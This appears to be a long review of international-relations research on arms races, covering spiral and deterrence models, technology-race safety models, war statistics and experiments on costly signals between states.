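Jervis and others often blamed growing suspicion on psychological bias. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that it can also arise between states that reason correctly. In his model, each state either is greedy or wants only security, and either trusts its rival or fears it. Each state's intelligence about the other is private, so neither knows how frightened the other is. The states choose whether to build arms and whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two states that wanted only security would have no reason to fight.

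In one equilibrium of Kydd's model, peaceful and trusting states refrain from building, while peaceful but fearful ones build. A build-up can therefore come from either greed or fear. To illustrate with figures that are not Kydd's, suppose that a rival first puts the chance of greed at 30 per cent, that greedy states always build and that half of all peaceful states are fearful enough to build. After the build-up, the chance of greed is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46 per cent. The rival has good reason to be more afraid than before, even though it has allowed for the possibility that the other side is merely frightened.

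Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals caused by the security dilemma alone from those caused by blunders. One such blunder is the belief that others give way when threatened, which he attributes to Kaiser Wilhelm II among others. A government that races to intimidate holds something close to this belief. Kydd's result gives governments that do not hold it a reason for caution, since even a state that arms only from fear will look more dangerous afterwards.

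The same logic allows a state to reassure its rival by holding back. In the example, if a state does not build, its rival's estimate of the chance that it is greedy falls from 30 per cent to zero. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would lose a great deal from racing and war, are especially likely to signal peaceful intentions this way. A rich state with a comfortable lead has less reason to do so, although its restraint might matter more to its rival than any other state's.

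A concession must also involve a moderate risk. If the weapon that a state gives up has little military importance, a greedy state will give it up too. If it is vital, even a peaceful state will keep it. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to any state, and that a greedy state loses twice as much as a peaceful one by giving up a weapon, because it also loses a chance of conquest. The concession is then convincing only if the peaceful state loses between 2.5 and 5. If the technology also has civilian uses worth 4 to either kind of state, the peaceful state's military loss must be between 0.5 and 1. Restraint in a technology with large commercial value is therefore hard to use as reassurance, much as spending on it is hard to use as a sign of resolve.

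### Misreading and being misread

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has perceived, or about how much it now trusts you. Mistrust drives Kydd's spiral, and the other two determine how long a spiral lasts.

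They start with a game in which two states each choose a peaceful or a hostile action. A "bad" state always chooses the hostile one. A normal state prefers mutual peace, but it would rather be hostile than be the only one holding back. Suppose mutual peace is worth 1, mutual hostility 0, being hostile to a peaceful rival 0.5, and being peaceful towards a hostile one −1. Peace is then possible only if each state puts the chance that the other is bad at one third or less. If one is more suspicious than that, the other knows that it will be hostile and has to be hostile as well. In the illustration of Kydd's model, the build-up raised the rival's estimate from 30 to 46 per cent, which is above the one-third limit.

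In models of misperception, one state acts first and its rival may misread a peaceful action as a hostile one. If the rival initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the state is hostile and misreads peaceful actions one time in twenty, a single alarming report raises its estimate to 69 per cent. If it misread peaceful actions half the time, the same report would raise the estimate to only 18 per cent. Better intelligence therefore makes false alarms rarer but each one more convincing.

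The outcome depends on whether the first state knows that its rival has misread it. If it knows, it can excuse the rival's hostile response and keep acting peacefully until the rival sees it correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states then end up at peace. If it does not know, it sees only a hostile act. With the figures above, it now puts the chance that the rival is bad at 53 per cent, and in this version of the game a state moving first stops being peaceful above 47 per cent. It turns hostile, the rival sees nothing to change its mind, and neither tries peace again, though both wanted it.

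This trap is permanent partly because the model assumes, for simplicity, that each state cares only about its immediate payoff. A patient government might risk a peaceful gesture to find out what its rival is like. In a variant where governments remember only the latest exchange, the trap ends on its own. After enough time, many different accidents could have started the current hostility, so it reveals little about the rival, and a normal state tries peace again. With an error rate of one in twenty, states in the example make a fresh start every third period. With an error rate of one in a hundred, they do so only every twelfth, because each alarm is stronger evidence that the rival is hostile.

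In a later book, Kydd argued that tragic conflicts between states that want only security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree. In their model with short memories, better information makes such conflicts rarer but longer, so the share of time that states spend in them never falls towards zero. They think misreadings are usually private, since a country can rarely tell whether its rival sees its military spending as normal or as a provocation. Research programmes are even harder to read from outside. On this account, a state helps somewhat by watching a rival's laboratories, and considerably more by telling the rival what it thinks it has seen.

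### Was arming the best option?

A state may know all this and still have to arm. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges a build-up by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself and its other vital interests in the circumstances it faced. If so, arming was the right policy even if it provoked a war. Otherwise, the build-up and the race that followed reduced the state's own security. He calls such races suboptimal and holds that they make war unnecessarily likely.

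By this test, whether a race ends in war or peace does not prove whether racing was wise. A government has to compare racing with its alternatives and include the rival's fear among the drawbacks. In the earlier numerical example of deterrence, a government that considered the extra punishment but ignored the rival's greater fear of waiting would have armed by mistake. A government that considered both might still arm if it had strong grounds to think that the rival would attack anyway.

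The test is hard to apply because it depends on what the state could reasonably have known about its rival, and governments disagree about that for as long as the race lasts. The rival also has the same reasons to be afraid whether or not the state chose well.

### New weapons and unsafe weapons

The models of Kydd and of Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat arming as a single kind of act. Theorists disagree about whether racing for new technology raises or lowers the risk of war. Huntington held that racing in quality is safer than racing in numbers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports a 1984 finding by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito that races in quality make a state slightly more likely to start a war.

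Fearon's model suggests that the length of a lead could divide them. Two states with three units of arms each are safe if an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms to win. If a new weapon lowers that ratio to 1.1, a state that added one unit unnoticed could attack and win. If both states obtain the weapon at about the same time, they can build enough arms to be safe again, which is roughly what Huntington expected. If one obtains it well before the other, it can gain by attacking during its lead. How long leads last may differ from one technology to another.

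A rival may attack before this period begins, to stop the other side from completing the weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect intelligence about another state's weapons programme. The strong state's estimate of how soon the programme will finish predicts war better than the programme's existence does. A public demonstration that makes the weapon seem closer to completion could therefore provoke an attack that a vague rumour of research would not.

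Emery-Xu and colleagues study a different danger, that a state in a hurry will field a technology before it is safe. They have in mind weapons such as pathogens that could escape and harm every country, including the one that made them. In their model, two states with fixed research capabilities compete for the technology. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety reduces its performance in the race. The winner fields the technology, which works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

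Winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins and its technology works, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is the enmity between the two. When η is small, a state hardly minds which of them wins. When it is 1, the state finds defeat as bad as disaster. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where d is its lead in performance and m is what they call decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead settles the race. If two equally capable states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when m is 1, and to 88 per cent when m is 10. Cutting corners is therefore more tempting in decisive races, and in most cases the risk of disaster rises with m.

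They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 American officials could forecast how long the work would take. The government spent far more, and in 1945 it tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The example is mixed evidence for the model. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry in any case, and by the time of the test the physicists had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was improbable.

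The model also predicts that both sides take more risks when the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for instance when each runs dangerous tests. Some of the benefit of a state's caution then goes to its rival, so each is less careful. In one version with high enmity, safety falls by almost half. If democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, as the model's designers suppose, they will be less careful when they race an autocracy than when they race each other.

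### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows either capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. A state that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak, because it assumes it is probably behind. A strong one assumes it is ahead and can be careful. The effect of publishing both capabilities depends on the gap between them, because a state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from taking risks, while one that learns it is close has a great deal to gain.

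In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals the gap between them divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe. One ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.09 chooses 0.1, and so accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front.

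Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity at 0.9, the change comes when decisiveness, m, is about 6. States that do not know even their own capability never run greater risks than states that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps most early in research, when progress is uncertain, and does the most harm near the end. They warn that exaggerated talk of rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because states that believe it will act as though the race were decisive.

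Their historical cases fit the pattern loosely. They count South Africa as a case in which secrecy kept a close race from starting. It built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not race to match it. But few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known about the programme, so the case is weak evidence of how a capable rival would have behaved. In the wartime race for the bomb, secrecy had the opposite effect. The United States hurried partly because it could not tell how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

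### When a laggard gambles

A state that is behind in these races must act at once with the capability it has. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind can wait. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely both to win the competition and to cause a disaster.

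A simplified version shows the laggard's choice. Suppose that its loss is 1 in a disaster and 0.3 in a defeat, and that it expects certain defeat if it waits. If it deploys hastily, there is an even chance that the deployment achieves nothing and the laggard is defeated anyway. Otherwise the deployment brings either victory or disaster. The expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.15 plus the probability of disaster from hurrying, so the laggard will hurry if that probability is below 15 per cent. If the loss from defeat is 0.6, it will hurry if the probability is below 30 per cent. If its technology were so poor that a hasty deployment almost never won, it would wait in both cases.

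Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. A laggard waits if it is not very capable or if enmity is only moderate, in which case a wide gap is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles, and the risk of disaster falls when it catches up. They compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but near enough to win by cheating.

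The last result seems to contradict Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who find that a race is most dangerous when it is close and each side can see the other's progress. The two models differ mainly in whether waiting is possible. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that has caught up can expect a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, so it has a reason to wait. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, the race is decided at once, so waiting has no value. Which model fits a technology depends on whether governments believe the race will end soon.

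Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version if its chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent, even in a tie. If research brings that chance below 17 per cent, both always deploy it, and the overall risk of a disaster jumps. Further improvements then lower the risk again. When enmity is higher, safety research starts to reduce the overall risk sooner, because the states are already taking the larger risks and have less caution to give up.

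A government that hopes its visible lead will make a rival give up is counting on the rival being distant and not very hostile. A close or bitter rival may speed up instead. Even if the rival gave up, it would only have stopped competing for the technology. Neither model includes attacks between states, so neither directly shows whether a lead prevents war.

Both models also fix the enmity between the two states in advance, but Kydd's model suggests that a race can increase it. If a build-up gives a rival good reason to think that the leader is greedy, defeat will look worse to the rival. In the simplified example, a rival that comes to put the harm of defeat at 0.6 instead of 0.3 will accept twice the risk of disaster to avoid it. A lead wide enough to discourage the rival at the start of the race may therefore be too narrow later.

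The theorists also decide in advance what each state knows. But governments choose what to show, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and rivals can draw conclusions from that choice. If a state gains by showing a large lead and hiding a small one, a rival that sees nothing should suspect that the race is close. It then has the same reason to hurry as if it had seen the other state's progress.

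## Statistics on arms races, military spending and war

Some models predict that arming will make a rival hold back, and others predict that it will frighten the rival into arming or attacking. Since the 1970s political scientists have tried to find out which happens more often by listing disputes between states, noting which ones came after an arms race, and comparing how often each group ended in war. These counts are evidence of whether a rival then acted with more or less restraint, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it saw the effort or what it inferred.

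### Counting the disputes that became wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he fitted a smooth curve to each state's military spending, used it to estimate how fast that spending was growing beforehand, and multiplied the two growth rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, as did three of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of war and might well help to cause it. He also drew lessons for the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

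Critics objected to how Wallace measured races and to how he counted wars. His index multiplied the growth rates of two states' military spending. Two states that each raised spending by 10 per cent a year scored 100, but a state that raised it by 30 per cent beside a rival that raised it by 4 per cent scored 120, although it was arming almost alone. Wallace also counted wars by pairs of states, so a war between two alliances of three great powers each could enter his table as nine wars. The two world wars provided most of the evidence for his finding. One of his pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, whose fighting was the last episode of a war that had begun years earlier.

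Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, adjusted the coding and the index and repeated the test on major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 per cent), against 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). (The counts sometimes appear as 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, which swaps the rows and columns of his table and does not match his percentages.) Controlling for one-sided build-ups and for differences between the centuries did not change the result, and Diehl found no relationship between racing and escalation. If racing had made no difference, about two of the 12 disputes would have become wars, and three did, but the sample is too small to prove much either way and could easily miss a real effect.

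In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), the political scientist Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. One of her tests used Diehl's measure and covered all militarised disputes between major states, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force. Of the 53 disputes that followed a race, 14 became wars, compared with 17 of the other 204. If races and wars had no connection, about six of the 53 would have become wars, and a gap this wide would occur by chance roughly three times in ten thousand. Sample found a positive and significant link whichever measure and list she used. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

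She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were followed by war between the same countries within five years. A count by disputes would treat the Franco-German crisis over Morocco in 1911 as peaceful, for instance, although the two countries were at war in 1914. Counting wars over a longer period includes such cases, but it also makes it easier to blame a race for a war that had other causes.

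Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals (states that regard each other as enemies and competitors) show a similar pattern. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up, 20 (21%) caused at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 180 (8%) of the other 2,229. The measure of build-ups is still provisional.

| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
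| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Part of the fall since Wallace comes from the lists of disputes. Wars made up 26 per cent of his cases, 12 per cent of Sample's and 9 per cent of the newest set, because later researchers included many lesser confrontations. Even so, the three later counts give similar results for racing states, with between a fifth and a quarter of their disputes becoming wars. Most of these disputes therefore ended without war, but no count shows that racing states were less likely than others to let a dispute become one, as we would expect if arming made both sides more careful once a dispute had begun.

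Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the test to disputes involving minor states. The study found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely between two major states and between two minor states, but not between a major state and a minor state. Among major states, this pattern disappeared after the Second World War.

That last result matters most for the United States and China. One possible reason for it is that nuclear weapons make war between major states so dangerous that an arms race does little to make war more or less likely. Another is that major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that there is little data. Neither explanation implies that arms races helped keep the peace.

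### Wars that never started

The table includes only disputes that occurred, which creates a selection problem. If a race deters a rival from starting a dispute at all, that success does not appear in the table.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 hostile pairs of states. One group does not race and has 20 disputes, of which five become wars. The other group races, which scares off half of the challengers. Ten disputes remain, but they involve the most determined challengers, and four become wars. Racing has reduced both disputes and wars. Yet a researcher who looks only at disputes will find that 40 per cent escalated after a race and 25 per cent without one, and will conclude that racing is dangerous.

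The same method can also hide harm. If racing doubled the number of disputes to 40 and a quarter of them still became wars, the racing pairs would fight ten wars instead of five, but the method would show no difference because it compares only the share of disputes that become wars.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races without reference to disputes. They then compared strategic rivals that were racing with rivals that were not, from 1816 to 1993. The racing rivals had more disputes and more wars. Because hostility between two states might cause both the arming and the fighting, they also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps. The result held, and they concluded that arms races do not contribute to deterrence.

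This is the most direct statistical evidence against the idea that racing deters. Every pair in the study was a pair of rivals, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the racing pairs fought more. But a race may start because a rivalry has worsened. The editor of Huntington's essay made a similar point about governments that buy weapons because they expect to fight soon. No statistical model fully separates the effect of a race from that of the growing hostility that prompted it.

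In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to determine whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, for instance by strengthening hard-line politicians, or have only a spurious link to it because the same quarrel produces both. In her reply, *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, Sample (1998) called their discussion generally well reasoned and raised only a few concerns about their suggestions for further research.

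The issue in dispute between rivals is a good candidate for the common cause of arms races and war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* argues that threat alone does not explain races, because they are costly and threatened states should prefer to settle their differences first. It proposes that states race because they are uncertain about each other and the race reveals information. In its statistical tests, races are most likely where rivals compete over something that matters greatly to them. Sample's 2002 study found that disputes over territory are much more likely to escalate than other disputes under virtually all circumstances. A dispute over valuable territory could thus lead to a race and then a war even if the race itself did not make war more likely.

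If races reveal information, they should in theory help rivals avoid fighting, because each learns how much the other would endure. Gibler and colleagues found more disputes among racing rivals, so either the information arrives too late or it does not reassure them. The statistics don't show which. But they make it hard to claim that races usually deter, because a strong deterrent effect in the Gibler study would have to be hidden by an even stronger tendency for states to race just when war is near.

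### Seventy-five years of military budgets

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, examines what happens after a country raises its military budget, whether or not a rival does the same. It covers 161 countries over 75 years and 299 armed conflicts, including civil wars, that each caused at least 25 battle deaths a year.

The two economists compare each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting features such as a hostile neighbour. They also remove changes that affected all countries at once, and control for whether the country was in conflict the year before, which predicts conflict far better than its wealth or institutions.

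Without these adjustments, spending and conflict rise together. A 12 per cent increase in spending, the average size of a yearly change, goes with a 0.5 percentage point increase in the probability of conflict. With the adjustments, the link almost disappears. Governments often arm because they expect conflict, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that higher spending does not cause conflict in the short run.

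The conclusion fits recent decades better than the Cold War. The link estimated from data up to a given year is positive until 1997, but it is indistinguishable from zero after the Cold War. It had been weakening since the 1970s, as wars between states gave way to civil wars. The earlier estimates, which are less favourable to arming, may therefore be more informative about great-power races.

Over longer periods, the estimates show a small fall in conflict. About 15 years after a 12 per cent increase in military spending, the estimated probability that a country is in conflict is 0.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 26 per cent. If a country raised its military budget by 12 per cent every year for ten years, the budget would more than triple, and the probability of conflict would fall from roughly 26 per cent to 24 per cent.

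An unmeasured factor might explain this fall. The researchers estimate that, to erase the effect, it would need to be between 1.5 and 2 times as closely related to spending and conflict as the factors they did measure. Adding the size of the economy to the calculation changes little.

Benmelech and Monteiro's work on casualties suggests why the effect is small. A 12 per cent increase in spending by all the participants in a war raises yearly battle deaths by 1.8 per cent. The same increase by one country reduces its own deaths by 3.4 per cent but raises its chance of winning by only about half of one per cent. In the deterrence formula, larger budgets increase C, the rival's expected cost, and slightly reduce q, its chance of success, yet wars become only a little rarer. Benmelech and Monteiro attribute this to the tendency of countries already at war to stay at war. It would also be consistent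 with rivals doubting that a threat will be carried out, or fearing what will happen if they wait.

### Democracies, rebels and pairs of states

In democracies, a 12 per cent increase in military spending is followed in the long run by a fall in the probability of conflict equal to 3.6 per cent of the average. In autocracies the probability barely changes, rising by 0.8 per cent. Benmelech and Monteiro attribute this difference to intentions, because democracies seldom start aggressive wars and so, when they arm, are more likely to be deterring an attack than preparing one.

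If foreign governments reasoned in this way, a democracy that raced would have an advantage, because its rival would fear it less. But another of the paper's results counts against this reading. When Benmelech and Monteiro separate wars between states from wars between a government and rebels, they find that spending has no discernible effect on wars between states. The whole fall in conflict comes from fighting with rebels and other non-state groups, and only in countries with deep ethnic divisions, and rebels have little reason to care whether their government would invade its neighbours.

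The division into democracies and autocracies is also rough. Each year the researchers split the world's countries at the median of a democracy index, so half always count as democracies. The median over the whole period is only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many countries in the upper half would not strike most people as democratic.

Even the result for rebels is open to doubt. *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset* (Balestra and Caruso, 2026) found that unusually large deliveries of major weapons made a new civil conflict more likely in 46 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2022. Later deliveries did not predict earlier conflicts, which makes it less probable that governments were importing weapons for a war they saw coming. Balestra and Caruso counted only conflicts that began after at least three years of peace, whereas Benmelech and Monteiro counted every year in which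 a country was fighting. Larger forces may shorten some civil wars and help to start others. Imports also differ from military budgets, and neither result concerns rival states.

Benmelech and Monteiro's test of pairs of countries is the relevant one for rivals. They add together the two countries' military spending and test whether it predicts later conflict between them. When they count only direct conflict, in which the two states fight each other, spending has no statistically significant effect at any point in the following 20 years. When they also count indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, an 11 per cent increase in joint spending reduces the probability of conflict by about 5 per cent ten years later. The average probability for a pair is only 2 per cent a year, so this is a reduction of roughly 0.1 percentage points.

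The paper's summary presents this as evidence that spending reduces conflict between states, and suggests that the effect may be larger than for civil wars, but the evidence is weaker than the summary implies. It rests on at most 61 conflicts, and about 40 when the test covers only direct fighting. More seriously, Benmelech and Monteiro include only pairs of states that came into direct or indirect conflict at some time between 1948 and 2023. They exclude other pairs because some, such as Nigeria and Chile, were never likely to fight and would dilute any effect. But this rule also excludes every pair in which deterrence worked throughout, so the selection problem returns. When they include all pairs, the effect is no longer significant.

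Adding the two budgets together also hides which state is ahead. If one state spends 900 and its rival 100, the joint total rises by 9 per cent when the larger state raises its budget by a tenth, and by 10 per cent when the smaller one doubles its own. Most governments would regard the first as routine and the second as alarming. The claim that a visible lead deters is about the difference between two states' efforts, which the joint total cannot show.

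### Build-ups, alliances and shows of force

Diehl's *Armaments without War* (1985) tests more directly whether a display of effort makes a rival give way. It sorts confrontations that ended short of war into compromises, stalemates and capitulations. One-sided build-ups were not associated with any of these outcomes. Arms races were associated with more frequent capitulation and less frequent stalemate.

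The second finding concerns disputes in which both sides had been arming and one gave in, so a government deciding whether to race can't learn from it whether it would be the one to stand firm. Diehl thought that races might make resolve more important in a crisis without giving either side more of it. The usual argument for technological leadership is that one state pulls ahead and the other is impressed. One-sided build-ups are closer to that situation, and Diehl found no effect for them. The study leaves out confrontations that became wars and those that a build-up prevented.

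In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser compared two kinds of signal used in extended deterrence, the attempt to protect an ally. A formal alliance with a nuclear power ties that power's hands, while stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is closer to a sunk cost. They found that allies of nuclear powers faced fewer attacks, and that stationing weapons on their territory added no further protection.

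This agrees with Fearon's result that tying hands works better on average than sinking costs. It also suggests that expensive equipment adds little to an existing treaty commitment. Selection may explain part of the finding, because nuclear powers have reason to station weapons where they think an attack is most likely. Governments have also kept many deployments secret, so rivals may not have known of them.

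Abigail Post's *Flying to Fail* (2019) finds that displays of air power in crises did poorly as signals, and attributes this to how little they demand of the state that makes them. Aircraft are quick to send and easy to withdraw, and they put few lives at risk. The result fits the theory of costly signals, although a state may also send aircraft instead of troops because it cares less about the issue, in which case the rival is right to doubt its resolve.

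Both studies deal with commitments and force movements that the other side could connect with a particular ally or dispute. It can hardly make that connection with a research programme. If nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's territory add little to a promise to defend it, a distant laboratory is unlikely to add more, at least as a signal of resolve.

### Spending and technology

Most of these statistics measure money, which is their main weakness as evidence about technology races. Britain's naval budget fell during the ironclad race of the 1860s, so an index based on budget growth would miss one of the clearest technology races of the nineteenth century, though it would pick up the race in numbers between the French and German armies. Crescenzi and Diehl called in 1998 for less reliance on spending data, but Benmelech and Monteiro still had to use it, because budgets are the data available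 for many countries over many years.

Budgets are an even poorer guide when a technology has civilian uses, because private firms may pay for most of the work and their spending doesn't appear in military budgets. Budgets also don't show who is leading, how long the lead is likely to last or whether the rival knows about it, and the models of technology races depend on all three.

Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) examines the claim that war is more likely when technology favours the attacker, and calls the support for it "decidedly mixed". The major powers have not fought a general war since they acquired nuclear weapons, and states that share a border have fought much more often than states that do not. Both facts support the claim, because nuclear weapons and distance help the defender. If the claim is right, the effect of an arms race depends partly on which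 weapons the states build.

But Fearon's test concerns weapons that states already have, and the risks may differ while states are still competing to get them. A test of technology races would need a list of rivals that competed for particular technologies, with dates for when each side took the lead and evidence of what the other side knew. It would also need comparable rivals that chose not to compete. None of these studies isolates a technology race in this way.

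## Experiments on how people read costly signals

Counts of disputes and wars do not show what a rival inferred from a signal. Experimenters can study this by randomly giving people different versions of the same signal and comparing what they conclude. Most of these experiments have used threats, troop movements or concessions, and only a few a technology.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands, differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Quek added the two missing combinations.

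| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on whether it carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Payment later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall in the future. Keeping nuclear weapons at a base in Europe, for example, costs the United States about $260 million a year, by Quek's estimate. Reducible costs are costs a state pays now and can offset by carrying out its threat. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but will lose fewer people if it fights, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a settlement, though he also learned then that American forces had gone on high alert.

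When a government announces a long research programme, most of the cost is in future instalments, which a later government may cancel. The costs become sunk only as the government spends the money. If a programme costs 1 unit a year for ten years, and a rival sees a one-in-five chance of cancellation after each payment, the rival will expect total spending of about 4.5 units instead of 10.

Commercial returns do not make a programme a reducible cost in Quek's sense. A chip industry earns its money in peacetime, and a war would probably interrupt its sales, so the returns give a government no extra reason to fight. Research is a reducible cost only if it would lower the government's losses in the threatened war, for instance by producing drones that spare soldiers' lives.

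### Which threats people believed

In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and gave them a short scenario. In it, Country X and Country Z dispute a piece of territory, and X threatens war unless Z withdraws. Each participant read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

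| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat more believable than a costless one. High instalment costs added only 0.35, a difference that would appear by chance about one time in seven. Quek still concludes that all four kinds can work when the cost is high, because high instalments did slightly better than low ones. He suggests that people discount costs a state has yet to pay. If so, announcing a long programme may impress a rival less than a government hopes.

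Low costs helped only when they were reducible. In the other three experiments, a cost of 2 was no more effective than a cost of 0. The average was slightly lower at 2, though the difference could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Quek's participants could see that X had stopped at 2 on a scale that ran to 10, whereas rivals watching a research programme have to guess how much the other state could have spent.

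The wording of the scenario also had a large effect. A threat that costs nothing is the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a larger difference than the highest cost produced in three of them. Participants may have taken the threat more seriously when the scenario mentioned a penalty for breaking it, even a penalty of zero. Reducible costs produced the largest gain partly because they had the lowest rating at zero cost, and at a cost of 10 they did about as well as tied hands.

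### Signals that are honest but ignored

The participants in 2017 judged a dispute between two other countries. In earlier experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play a signalling game themselves, with real incentives, both online and in a laboratory with participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He randomly made some senders more resolved than others. The more resolved senders were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

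The signal's price was 2, which in theory was enough that only resolved senders would pay it, so a rational receiver would have treated it as proof of resolve. Even without the signal, threats that cost nothing deterred 51 per cent of those who received them online and 56 per cent in the laboratory. Quek's receivers did not reason as precisely as the rival in the island example. The experiments suggest that a signal can be honest and, in theory, expensive enough, yet have no effect because the other side has not worked out what it implies.

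### How prior outlook changes the reading

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment comparing members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, with the public. Both groups judged a state more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. The Knesset has only 120 seats, so any sample of its members is small, but the result suggests that costly signals also influence politicians, who might read signals more expertly than people recruited online.

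The legislators differed widely in how far they believed the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, but their military and political experience did not. The same signal could therefore persuade one government but not the next.

Prior outlook also matters when a state wants to reassure others. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran survey experiments on Americans about signals of peaceful intent, using the nuclear agreement with Iran as a case. The people who least needed reassurance changed their minds most, so concessions pushed opinions further apart. Kydd's model, in which restraint can reassure a frightened state, assumes that the state will draw the logical conclusion from that restraint, but the most frightened people may be the least likely to do so.

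*Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment on Americans, found a similar imbalance between threats and concessions. Participants took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Quek asked whether a state would carry out a threat, while this experiment measured how hostile its actions seemed. Together, the results suggest a problem for a government that races to deter, because a modest effort may do little to convince a rival that the state will fight but still convince it that the state is hostile. However, the two experiments used different scenarios, and nobody seems to have asked both questions about the same technology programme.

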